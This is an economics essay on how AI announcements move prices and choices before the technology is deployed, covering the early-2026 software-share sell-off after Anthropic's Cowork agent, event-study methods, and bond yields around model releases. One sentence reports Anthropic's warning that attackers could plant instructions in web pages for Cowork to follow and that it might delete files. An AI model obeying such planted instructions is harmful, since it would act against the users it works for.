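# Economic effects of AI announcements before the technology is deployed

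## How an announcement can change an economy before the technology is used

People usually hear about a new technology well before it is widely used, and some act on what they hear. Investors sell shares in companies that the technology might displace. Firms order equipment early or delay buying it, workers avoid trades they expect to disappear, and students choose a different degree. Economists use the term "anticipation effect" for a change in current prices or behaviour caused by expectations about the future.

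Many recent examples involve artificial intelligence. Researchers have studied software shares after the AI company Anthropic released its work agents in early 2026, government bond yields around the release of new AI models, investment in data centres, layoffs that employers link to AI, and students' choice of degree since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared. Older episodes are useful because their outcomes are known. They include the horse-wagon drivers before the motor truck, the Model 91 computer that IBM promised in the 1960s, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s. More recently, truck drivers were warned that self-driving vehicles were coming, and in 2016 a prominent researcher advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans.

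### Four dates

An announcement is any public demonstration, preview, release or forecast from which people learn that a capability exists or is coming. The release is the day outsiders can first use the product. Wide deployment comes when firms use it in ordinary production on a scale that can change output or costs. The effects appear in statistics on output, jobs or prices some time later, often after years.

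Some of these dates can coincide. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with little warning, so most people learned that it existed and that they could use it at about the same time. The dates can also be years apart, as when a company demonstrates a machine long before anybody can buy one.

Releasing an AI product is different from deploying it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the benefits and risks of AI arrive with deployment, at the end of a long causal chain. They divide the chain into four stages: developers find a method, somebody builds a usable product from it, individuals learn to work with the product, and organisations, and sometimes laws, change to suit it. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in a speech published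 in February (Federal Reserve, 2026) that most businesses using AI were still experimenting or running pilots, and that some had abandoned their trials.

Whether AI had reached wide deployment by late 2026 depends on the measure. In the US Census Bureau's biweekly survey of firms, 3.7 percent reported in September 2023 that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent did so by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). When the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, the share rose to about 18 percent. Weighting those answers by employment raises the figure to 32 percent, because large firms use AI more (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). By early October 2026 the unweighted share was 24.6 percent, according to Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

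Other measures give much higher numbers. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of firms paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so a firm can count as a user even if it uses AI very little.

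So far, firms have reported little effect from AI. Nine in ten of the executives saw no impact on employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years. In the Census survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the last six months. Averages like these could still hide sizeable effects in a few occupations. Heavy American investment in computers between the 1970s and the 1990s also brought no visible gain in efficiency, which economists called the productivity paradox, but the gains came later. Fortune (2026) describes a research brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that draws the parallel with AI. Part of any such lag comes from the statistics themselves. American statisticians, for example, began to count software purchases as investment only in 1999.

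### Why the future matters now

A share is a claim on payments that a company will make for decades. To find what it is worth today, an investor adds up the expected payments and shrinks each one according to how far off it is:

PV = D₁/(1+r) + D₂/(1+r)² + D₃/(1+r)³ + …

PV is the present value, D₁ is the payment expected in one year, D₂ the payment in two years, and so on. The discount rate r is the yearly return that investors require.

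If investors expect a software company to pay $10 per share every year indefinitely, and the discount rate r is 8 percent, each share is worth 10/0.08, or $125. An AI company then demonstrates a rival product, and investors conclude that customers will start to leave in five years and that the payments will halve to $5 a year from the sixth year on. Losing $5 a year forever would lower the share's value by $62.50 if the loss started at once, but because it starts after five years, the drop is about $42.50. The share is now worth about $82, a third less than the day before, although the company's sales, staff and profits have not changed.

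The same formula applies to bonds, but the payments on a government bond are fixed by contract, so news about technology can change its price only through r. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save today, and lenders can ask for a higher rate.

Other decisions have no market price but depend just as much on expectations about the distant future. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will earn the returns on it until the 2060s or later. A truck driver's experience is worth little in another trade, and a company that has built a data centre cannot get back the money it spent. Because these choices are hard to reverse, a forecast can change them long before it comes true. It can also lead people to put off choosing. The option value of waiting is the economic term for what a buyer or investor gains by postponing a decision until more is known.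 Waiting also means going without something, such as a computer or a salary for a year, so people wait when they expect to learn enough in the meantime to make up for the loss.

Nearly all the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect from AI so far. Yet on average they predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. A manager who expects AI to cut employment at her firm has a reason to leave a vacancy open this year, whatever AI can do there today.

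When many people act on the same expectation, they can move the whole economy. Macroeconomists use the term news shock for information that changes expected future total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) but not current productivity. Beaudry and Portier argue in *Stock Prices, News and Economic Fluctuations* that such shocks drive most of the business cycle, although in the short run they look like ordinary swings in demand. Spending prompted by the news also affects people who never heard it. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), data-centre construction was already pushing up interest rates in 2026, while the productivity gains that might justify it were still uncertain.

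### News that is true, false or early

In the software example, the share fell from $125 to $82. If customers do begin to leave after five years, the news was true and $82 was the right price. If the rival product never works well enough and nobody leaves, the share was worth $125 all along, and anyone who sold at $82 lost about a third of its value because of false news.

A third possibility, common in the history of technology, is that the customers leave as forecast, but after ten years instead of five. Because the loss was further away, the share was worth about $96. Some fall was justified, but the price fell too far.

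In all three cases, the share trades at $82 on the day of the announcement, and the cases can remain indistinguishable for years. At the end of the sixth year, with every customer still in place, the record is the same whether the news was false or early. Similarly, an observer in the middle of the productivity paradox could reasonably have decided that computers were a disappointment.

An announcement that comes true later than expected usually hurts shareholders less than one that never comes true. For someone who has made a choice that is hard to reverse, it can be just as bad. If a company borrows to fill a building with chips, expecting customers in two years, and they arrive in year eight, the chips will be obsolete and the loan will have come due long before. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's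 chairman, described a wider version of this risk in November 2026. He warned that after heavy investment "expected returns could turn down and equity valuations could fall", followed by a slowdown and higher unemployment. That could happen even if AI eventually delivers everything its builders expect.

An announcement usually contains two claims, one about what a machine can do and another about how the economy will change as a result, and the first can be right while the second is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about what 2026 would look like. They judge that his predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but that his predictions about its social effects mostly did not even get the direction right.

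Firms also misjudge the timing of their own plans. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares how many businesses told the Census Bureau they expected to use AI in six months with how many did. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectation. According to the trade publication TechInformed, firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. Firms make these decisions themselves and were forecasting only six months ahead, so outsiders should not be expected to do better over ten years.

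### Three ways to measure anticipation

Prices move every day for many reasons, so a researcher's main problem is to work out what would have happened without the announcement. Economists' methods differ mostly in how they do this.

**Event studies** work on share prices. The researcher picks the date of the news and asks how much of a share's movement on that date the general market does not explain. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the standard procedure. First take a stretch of earlier trading, commonly 120 days, and fit a line that relates the share's daily return to the market's:

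predicted return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market and α is its average drift. Then subtract:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

If a share has a β of 1.2 and an α of zero, and the market falls 1 percent on the day of an announcement, the line predicts that the share will fall 1.2 percent. If it falls 6 percent instead, its abnormal return is −4.8 percent. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return, and averaging over many firms cancels much of the noise.

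The method works best on sudden news with a clear date. Takeovers are the classic example of its success. Across 663 takeovers between 1960 and 1985, shareholders in the target companies gained more than 20 percent on average, while the buyers' share prices hardly moved. Precise timing matters a great deal. In MacKinlay's calculation for 50 firms and a true effect of 1 percent, a test on daily returns detects the effect 94 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a test on monthly returns.

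**Comparisons of exposed and less exposed groups** suit outcomes that change slowly, such as hiring or university applications. AI exposure is the share of an occupation's or a firm's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, and it does not show whether anyone will lose a job. If advertisements for highly exposed jobs fall 20 percent in the two years after an announcement and those for less exposed jobs fall 15 percent, the researcher attributes the extra 5 points to AI. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which researchers can check only for the years before the announcement. The comparison also misses effects common to both groups, so if the news frightened every employer equally, the measured effect would be zero.

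In **information experiments**, researchers make the announcement themselves. They ask people what they expect, show a random half of them a piece of information, such as an expert forecast about jobs in their field, and then ask everyone about their expectations and plans. Because the split is random, differences between the two halves can be attributed to the information. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews many such studies and the ways they go wrong. Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and adjust their answers. The information may also change several beliefs at once. For example, a student who reads that AI will replace accountants may become more pessimistic about the whole economy and choose differently for that reason. Participants who say they plan to change degree may also not do so.

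### Leaks, other news and actual use

Information often gets out before the official date. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) stresses that the event date is, strictly, the day the market first learns the news. For a technology, that day can be hard to find. Suppose, in the earlier software example, that rumours had already convinced investors there was an even chance of the bad outcome. The share would stand at about $104 the night before the announcement, then fall to $82 when the announcement removed the doubt. The researcher would record a loss of about a fifth, although the news as a whole had reduced the share price by a third. A release can even raise the share prices of the firms it threatens, if investors had feared a better technology.

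Share prices seem to start reacting to new AI models before their release. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares firms whose shares are highly sensitive to AI with firms whose shares are not, from five days before each major model release to ten days after. For releases by five leading developers, the gap in cumulative abnormal returns reaches about 3.5 percent and begins to open before the release date. Much of the long-run difference between the two groups builds up outside release weeks, so a study of release days alone would miss it. MacKinlay describes the same problem with new regulations, which politicians debate for months while prices gradually adjust. Studies of such rules have often found no effect, and it is hard to know whether the rules had none or whether the studies missed it because there was no clear date to measure from.

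An obvious remedy is to look at more days around the announcement, but this creates the second problem, because a longer period can include other news. A company may report its profits in the same week, or a rival may publish its own model a day later. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) has this problem with capability disclosures on 23 and 24 February 2026, and proposes treating the two days as one event as a check. The problem is worse over periods of years. For example, ChatGPT appeared while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly, and higher rates reduce hiring with or without AI.

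The hardest problem in studying recent AI is separating the effects of expecting the technology from the effects of using it, because the occupations most exposed to AI are also the ones in which people are most likely to be using it already. If a publisher advertises fewer jobs for copywriters in 2026, its managers may expect AI to write the copy in 2028, or AI may be writing it now, and the job figures are the same either way. Timing helps, since nobody can use a product before its release. Adoption data also help. In September 2023, under 4 percent of American firms used AI in production, so actual use could hardly explain a broad change in hiring, but by late 2026 it could explain a fair amount. Information experiments avoid the problem because both halves of the participants have the same access to the technology and only one half has read the forecast.

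## Software shares after Anthropic's work agents, January to February 2026

In January and February 2026, investors sold shares in software and data companies heavily, and most news reports blamed Claude Cowork, a new product from Anthropic. Anthropic had only just released Cowork, so hardly any company could have been using it in ordinary work, and the large software makers were still meeting their profit forecasts. If Cowork caused the fall in share prices, investors were reacting almost entirely to effects they expected it to have later.

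### What Anthropic had released

Anthropic introduced Cowork on 12 January as an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Users gave it access to a folder on their computer and described the result they wanted. The launch post, Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), included examples such as sorting and renaming files, turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, and drafting a report from scattered notes. With a Chrome add-on, Cowork could also work on websites.

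Cowork was a research preview, an early version that Anthropic released to learn how people would use it. At first only subscribers to Max, the company's most expensive plan for individuals, could use it, and only on Apple computers. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got access on 16 January, business customers on 23 January and Windows users on 10 February. Anthropic warned in the launch post that Cowork might delete files if it misread an instruction, and that attackers could plant instructions in web pages for it to follow.

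On 30 January Anthropic added eleven plug-ins to Cowork, each bundling instructions, links to a company's data and ready-made commands for one kind of job. According to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, the legal plug-in could review documents, flag risks and track compliance, and others covered sales, finance, marketing and biology research. The plug-ins were also a research preview. Users' copies stayed on their own machines, and firms could not set up private plug-in stores until 24 February, when Anthropic announced them in *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise* (2026). The plug-in website included an instruction to have licensed attorneys review everything the legal tool produced (Reinicke, Easton and Ren, *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market*).

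### The falls and the first rebound

Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, dates the legal plug-in to 2 February, but Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) covered the plug-ins on Friday 30 January. The heaviest selling came two trading days later, on Tuesday 3 February. Investors also reacted slowly when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Share prices moved only after the first adoption figures and analyses appeared, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Investors reacted almost at once to a later Chinese model, Kimi K3.

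The selling on 3 February started in London, before the New York exchanges opened. Legal publishers fell hardest. The Star's *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reports that RELX, the British owner of the legal database LexisNexis, lost 14 percent and its Dutch rival Wolters Kluwer lost about 13 percent. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost 16 percent. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, lost 19.7 percent, and the financial data provider FactSet lost 10.5 percent.

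By the afternoon the selling had spread to companies that sell no legal products or services. PayPal, Expedia and the tax-software maker Intuit each dropped more than 10 percent, according to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Disruption Fears Roil Software Industry, and the Stock Market*. A Goldman Sachs basket of American software shares fell 6 percent and an index of financial companies fell almost 7 percent, according to Oninvest, a financial news site.

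On Thursday 5 February Thomson Reuters raised its dividend and reported results close to forecast, but its shares fell another 5.6 percent, Singh and Ahmed of Reuters reported. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, the same day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, links a further 10 percent drop in FactSet's shares to that model's skill at financial research. Buyers returned on Friday, but Thomson Reuters' Canadian shares still ended the week 20 percent down, their steepest weekly fall ever, according to Bloomberg (2026).

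A second sell-off, in security-software shares, followed on 20 February, when Anthropic presented a tool that finds and repairs security flaws in code. By 23 February the S&P Software & Services Index was 25 percent below its 12 January level, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, and was showing the first signs of recovery. The next day Anthropic announced plug-ins that connect Cowork to existing products, including Salesforce, FactSet and Docusign. Shares in Thomson Reuters, whose chief executive spoke at the event, rose 11 percent and shares in RELX rose 5.5 percent, the Law Gazette reported.

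The selling also spread to loans. Software companies account for about 13 percent of the riskier corporate loans that banks arrange and sell to investors, according to iTiger's *The $1.6 Trillion Meltdown That Swept Through Software Stocks*. Over four weeks, more than $17.7 billion of American technology loans fell to prices at which investors doubt that the borrower will repay (Ford and Reinicke, 2026, *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path*). A company whose loans trade at such prices has to pay more to borrow again, even if it has lost no customers.

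### How much value investors wiped out

Reported losses from the sell-off range from $285 billion to $2 trillion. The figures are mostly compatible because they cover different shares over different periods. The largest comes from JPMorgan analysts quoted in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn't derail the AI bull market* (Edwards, 2026).

| Loss | Shares covered | Period | Source |
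|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | Software, financial services and asset management | 3 February | Reinicke and colleagues |
| $291 billion | 138 shares in State Street's software fund | 3 February, up to late afternoon | The Wall Street Journal |
| About $300 billion | Two S&P indexes of software, financial data and stock exchanges | 3 February | Oninvest |
| $611 billion | 164 software, financial services and asset management shares | 2 to 6 February | Bloomberg |
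| Almost $1 trillion | Shares in the iShares software fund | Seven days to about 4 February | Ford and Reinicke |
| About $1 trillion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to 5 February | Singh and Ahmed |
| $1.6 trillion | Shares in State Street's software fund | From the start of 2026 | iTiger |
| About $2 trillion | Software companies in the S&P 500 | From their peak, within twelve months | Edwards |

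Some retellings attach a number to the wrong shares or days. Kahn describes the $285 billion as a loss on technology shares in the 24 hours after the tool came out, although the figure includes banks and fund managers and dates from the second trading day. JPMorgan measured the $2 trillion loss from the peak, as part of a 34 percent fall over twelve months, but Edwards himself writes that it vanished "last week". Fortune (2026) later gave the period as "two weeks and change". In the week Edwards refers to, the S&P 500 software and services index lost about 8 percent, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

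Software shares did lose a trillion dollars of market value after 28 January, but Cowork cannot explain all of the loss. Microsoft lost $357 billion, more than a third of the total, on 29 January, the day before Anthropic released the plug-ins. Its shares fell after it reported slower growth in its cloud business and investors worried about its spending on AI.

### How a share can fall while profits hold

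Software companies' profits gave investors little reason to sell. ServiceNow and Salesforce, two of the largest makers of business software, had neither missed their profit forecasts nor reported losing customers to AI. Analysts expected profits at software and services companies in the S&P 500 to grow 19 percent in 2026, up from the 16 percent they had forecast a few months earlier. But investors were paying much less for each dollar of expected profit. The price of Goldman Sachs's basket of software shares fell to 21 times expected profits, a record low, from more than 100 times in late 2021.

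A standard formula shows how both can happen. If a company's dividend grows at the same rate forever, the present value of all its future dividends comes to

price = next year's dividend / (required return − growth rate)

Suppose next year's dividend is $1, investors require a return of 9 percent a year, and they expect the dividend to grow 5 percent a year. The share is worth 1/(0.09 − 0.05), or $25. If a product demonstration then persuades them that growth will be 4 percent, next year's dividend is still $1, but the share is worth 1/(0.09 − 0.04), or $20, which is 20 percent less. A rise in the required return from 9 to 10 percent would lower the price by the same amount, so a fall of this size could also have happened just because investors became less certain about a company's future.

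The price moves so much because most of it depends on dividends many years away. The first five dividends account for only 17 percent of the $25 share's value. A good quarterly report therefore does little to settle an argument about the 2030s. Ben Snider, Goldman Sachs's chief strategist for American shares, said during the sell-off that near-term results would often be "insufficient to disprove the long-term downside risk".

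The example assumes the damage is permanent. If growth drops to 4 percent for ten years and then returns to 5 percent, the share price falls only about 7 percent. An investor who sold at a 20 percent discount because of an AI agent was in effect betting that software companies would never regain their old growth rate.

Salesforce's shares traded at 14 times expected profit, against an average of 46 over the previous decade. If the company paid out all its profit and investors required a 9 percent annual return, expected growth would be nearly 7 percent a year at the old ratio and nearly 2 percent at the new one. Some of the decline in expected growth would have happened without AI, as the company grew larger.

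Investors had concrete reasons to doubt software companies' long-run growth. Most business software companies charge by the seat, a yearly fee for each employee who uses the program. In *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, Dubach (2026) gives the example of a firm where ten agents do the work of 100 people, which can keep the software and still cancel most of its seats. (A strategist at the investment bank Jefferies coined "SaaSpocalypse" for the sell-off, from SaaS, or software as a service, which customers rent over the internet.) Customers may also build their own replacements. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, built a web-publishing system to replace one it had rented, and saved tens of thousands of dollars a year.

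Dubach argues that these threats apply to some products much more than to others. A company can switch its tool for writing marketing copy fairly easily, but replacing its accounting system is slow, expensive and risky, and often involves regulators. An agent also still needs the records in that system. On this view, investors were wrong to mark down both kinds of software alike. Analysts at the research firm Gartner similarly thought Cowork could disrupt individual office tasks but could not replace the applications that run a company's critical operations.

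### Whether Cowork caused the fall

The pattern of losses on 3 February is the best evidence that Anthropic's news caused them. The companies that fell most sold roughly what the legal plug-in offered. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell 1.6 percent that day. If software and legal-service shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the index, the general market explains about 1.9 points of each fall, leaving an abnormal return of about −4 percent for Goldman's software basket and −18 percent for LegalZoom. Security companies fell after the security tool, and Thomson Reuters rose on the day of the partnership event, so the shares affected changed with Anthropic's news.

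The plug-in's abilities were hardly new. Two start-ups, Harvey and Legora, had been selling AI tools to lawyers for some time, and investors had valued Harvey at $5 billion the previous June. Reinicke and colleagues suggest that the seller made the difference. Harvey and Legora rent their models from companies such as Anthropic, while Anthropic makes its own and could enter one industry after another. Investors who believed this had reason to sell shares even in industries for which Anthropic had not yet built anything.

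The attribution is much weaker for the sector as a whole. Software shares had been falling for months before anyone outside Anthropic had seen Cowork:

- The iShares software fund lost 15 percent in January, its worst month since 2008, and 3 February was its sixth losing day in a row.
- Salesforce was 48 percent below its record of December 2024, and ServiceNow 57 percent below its peak of January 2025.
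- RELX had almost halved from its peak of February 2025.
- Over three months, software had lagged the S&P 500 by nearly 24 percentage points, close to the widest gap in three decades, according to Kitco's *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026).

Anticipation of AI may have caused part of that earlier decline, but Cowork cannot have caused any of it. The broader market does not explain the decline, since the S&P 500 was flat for the year on 6 February while S&P's index of North American software companies was down more than 20 percent (Struta, 2026).

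Disappointing company results also contributed to the fall in software shares. ServiceNow fell 10 percent and the German software maker SAP 15 percent after reporting in late January. Only 71 percent of software companies in the S&P 500 had beaten revenue forecasts so far that earnings season, compared with 85 percent of technology companies overall. Other firms also released AI products around the same time as Anthropic. Google released a tool that generates playable virtual worlds in the last week of January, and investors sold shares in video-game companies. OpenAI released a new coding model on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6.

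Some of the selling had little to do with investors' views of software. Hedge funds' net holdings of software shares fell from 18 percent of their exposure in 2023 to under 3 percent by 3 February. JPMorgan's analysts said investors' rush to cut risk had deepened the slump, and gold and bitcoin also fell sharply that week. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares often have to sell when prices drop, which pushes prices down further.

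Anthropic's plug-ins were probably the main cause of the unusually large one-day losses at legal and data publishers. Cowork was one of several causes of the software sector's 25 percent decline between 12 January and 23 February, and nobody has isolated its share.

### Two fears that seemed to contradict each other

On 3 February Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, told clients that the beliefs behind the sell-off were "internally inconsistent" (Fortune, 2026). Investors were marking down the large cloud companies because their spending on AI might never pay off, and software companies because AI would be so useful that it would replace their products. Arya argued that if agents replace software on a large scale, customers will pay heavily to use them and the data centres will earn back their cost. If customers do not pay, then agents are not replacing much software and the software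 companies are safe.

The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, described the two fears as conflicting trades made at the same time. But the investors selling Microsoft because of its data centres may not be the ones selling Salesforce because of agents. Each group can be consistent, although they cannot both be right about the same years.

Spending on AI chips could prove unprofitable and AI could still replace business software, because the two outcomes depend on different years. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so a cloud company needs paying customers soon. A software company's share price depends mostly on profits after 2030. If agents become good enough to replace business software only in 2033, the chips that companies bought in 2026 will have earned too little, but the software companies will still lose their customers.

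An investor who is unsure whether AI will succeed can consistently fear both that it will hurt software companies and that it will disappoint. Suppose a cloud company's share will be worth $150 if AI succeeds and $50 if it disappoints. At first she puts the chance of success at 70 percent, which makes the share worth $120, and she values a software company's share at $100 either way. After seeing Cowork, she expects that success would cut the software share's value to $60. The cloud companies' spending plans also lead her to lower her estimate of the chance of success to 50 percent. The cloud share's value then falls to $100 and the software share's to $80.

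Competition could also undermine Arya's argument that the two fears conflict. If several companies offer equally good agents, prices may fall close to cost, and customers would keep most of the gain while software makers and data centre owners both earn less. His objection is still a good one against anyone who is certain that both fears will come true over the same period.

### Share prices around 29 model releases

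A single episode cannot show how investors usually respond to AI news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, by the economists Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, covers 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers. The economists first built an index of growth in AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI traffic. They then estimated how strongly each American company's share price had moved with the index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the overall market.

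Every week from March 2024 to March 2026, the study sorted the companies into five groups of about 680, from least to most sensitive, and compared the top group with the bottom one. From the day of a major developer's release to five trading days after it, the top group beat the bottom group by 1.7 percent. The gap shrinks to 0.9 percent after adjustment for other known drivers of share returns, such as company size and recent momentum, and is then only weakly significant. The gap after a typical release is therefore a percent or two, far smaller than the falls of 3 February.

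Over the whole period, the top group earned 0.60 percent a week more than the bottom group, or 0.34 percent more excluding the weeks of major releases. After adjustment for standard risk factors, the bottom group lost 0.32 percent a week and the top group gained 0.22 percent, so the bottom group's losses account for more of the gap than the top group's gains.

The results are hard to apply to software companies. Highly sensitive companies are not necessarily AI companies, and high-technology shares had an average sensitivity close to zero. The most sensitive company in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, which makes advertising software for mobile apps. Its share price had tended to rise as AI use grew, yet it was among the companies that lost at least $50 billion of value in the early 2026 sell-off. The measure, which averages two years of co-movement, did not predict that investors would turn against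 the company. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately developers, and two years is a short period for a study of share returns.

The same paper cites Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), which found that after ChatGPT's release, shares in the companies whose employees' work was most exposed to generative AI rose by about 5 percent relative to the least exposed. The effect was stronger for companies that owned valuable data. Investors in 2022 and 2023 therefore treated exposure mainly as a chance to cut costs or raise output. In February 2026, however, shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and FactSet, whose main business is selling data, were among those that fell most. The two findings are compatible because a company gains when AI does its employees' work at lower cost and loses when AI does the work its customers pay for, and a publisher of legal research faces both effects.

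### Older companies before the spread of computers

Something similar may have happened in the 1970s, according to *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (2001) by the economists Bart Hobijn and Boyan Jovanovic. In 1972 American shares were worth more than a year's national output. By 1974 their value had fallen to 45 percent of output, where it roughly stayed for about ten years before climbing to more than twice output by the end of the 1990s. Computers and cheap chips spread through most offices only during the recovery.

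They argue that by early 1973 investors could foresee that information technology would transform business. The established companies had managers, staff and equipment suited to the old methods, and many resisted the change, so investors lowered the value of their shares. The companies that would profit either did not exist yet or had no listed shares. Takeovers that might have forced the older companies to adapt were too rare until the mid-1980s. Total share value therefore fell on good news about technology and rose again when the new companies joined the stock market.

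The oil price quadrupled in the winter of 1973 to 1974, and inflation and a recession followed, which could also explain the timing. Hobijn and Jovanovic answered that the industries that later invested most in information technology had lost the most value, which one would not expect from an oil shock. Their argument still depends on investors having recognised the importance of computers in 1973, which share prices alone cannot prove.

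Their mechanism suggests caution about the 2026 totals, because Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in February of that year. When investors concluded that business would pass from Salesforce to Anthropic, the stock indexes showed the loss but not the matching gain. The $285 billion measures what shareholders in certain listed companies lost, and owners of private AI companies may have gained part of it.

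### Prices and revenues through late 2026

The rebound of 24 February did not end the slump. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, pessimism peaked in April, and by 13 October a software fund had gained 41 percent from its April level. A gain of that size makes up for a fall of 29 percent. Jose (2026), in the Reuters article *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, reported that American software shares reached new highs for the year in early October, and that several analysts concluded from the sharp rise in expected earnings that fears of AI had been largely overstated. In late November Emily Herbert (2026), in a Financial Times article published in Arabic by Al Bayan, found software and chip shares level with each other for the year, after a steep autumn fall in AI-related shares.

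Software companies had tried to support their share prices during the slump. Between 12 January and the end of the winter they authorised $70.5 billion of share buybacks, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Carew and Ahmed of Reuters. A board that buys back shares believes investors have priced them too low, and the boards that acted early in 2026 bought before the recovery. The companies could not also spend that money on new products to compete with agents.

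Thomson Reuters gives the clearest view of how business went at a company investors had singled out. In the third quarter its revenue grew 10 percent to $1.83 billion, and its main business, data and software for lawyers, tax specialists and companies, grew by more than 10 percent, according to APA's *Thomson Reuters Umsatz steigt um 10 Prozent* (2026). The company raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year from about 8 percent to between 8.5 and 9 percent. Total profit fell to $339 million from $423 million a year before, according to The Canadian Press's *Thomson Reuters reports Q3 profit down from year ago* (2026), but adjusted profit per share, which leaves out items the company regards as unusual, rose 13 percent.

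These results suggest that anyone who sold in February expecting customers to leave within months was wrong. They are much weaker evidence about profits in the 2030s, which accounted for most of the lost value, and a rise in the share price is also a forecast of those profits. AI has also brought the company some income so far. Revenue at its news agency, Reuters, grew 12 percent in the quarter, partly because AI developers paid to train their models on its reports.

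## Government bond yields around fifteen AI model releases, 2023 to 2024

A US government bond, or Treasury bond, makes fixed payments, so news about AI can move its price only by changing its yield, the return investors require. Long-term bond yields are therefore a way to find out whether investors expect AI to change the whole economy, not just some companies' profits.

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that government bond yields fell around the main AI model releases of 2023 and 2024. Standard theory predicts that yields will rise if investors expect AI to speed up growth, and economists still disagree about why they fell.

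### Why expected AI should move interest rates

People who expect to be much richer save less and borrow more, which raises interest rates.

The prospect of a catastrophe also raises interest rates. Someone who thinks AI may have killed everyone by 2050 has little use for a bond that pays in 2055, and will spend the money now unless the bond offers a much higher return. An expected end to scarcity raises rates too, because an extra dollar is worth nothing to people who already have everything they want. Economists call these two outcomes "doom" and "bliss". Bond yields alone cannot show which one investors expect, since money loses its use in both.

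Uncertainty about how AI will affect incomes pushes interest rates down. Losing a fifth of one's income hurts more than gaining a fifth helps, so people who are unsure which to expect save more as a precaution.

Andrews and Farboodi put these forces into one equation. In simplified form it is

r ≈ ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²nσ²

r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) for lending n years ahead, and ρ is people's impatience, the return they would want even if nothing were going to change. δ is the yearly probability of doom or bliss, μ is the expected yearly growth of consumption, and σ measures people's uncertainty about that growth rate. γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. A high γ means people strongly dislike being poor now and rich later, so expected growth has a large effect on interest rates.

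If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2 percent a year, the interest rate is about 3 percent. If AI leads them to expect 10 percent growth, the rate rises to 11 percent. A 1 percent yearly chance of doom or bliss adds another point. Both changes shift rates by the same amount for loans of any length. Uncertainty about growth lowers rates more on longer loans, because an error in the growth rate compounds. If σ is 2 percentage points, this uncertainty takes 0.2 points off the ten-year rate and 0.6 points off the thirty-year rate.

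Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied the long-known link between growth and interest rates to AI in *AGI and the EMH*. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors collectively know. If investors expected explosive growth or extinction within 30 to 50 years, real interest rates on loans of that length should have been high, but they were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that transformative AI, meaning AI that would cause either outcome, was probably decades away, or else investors were badly wrong about how soon it would come.

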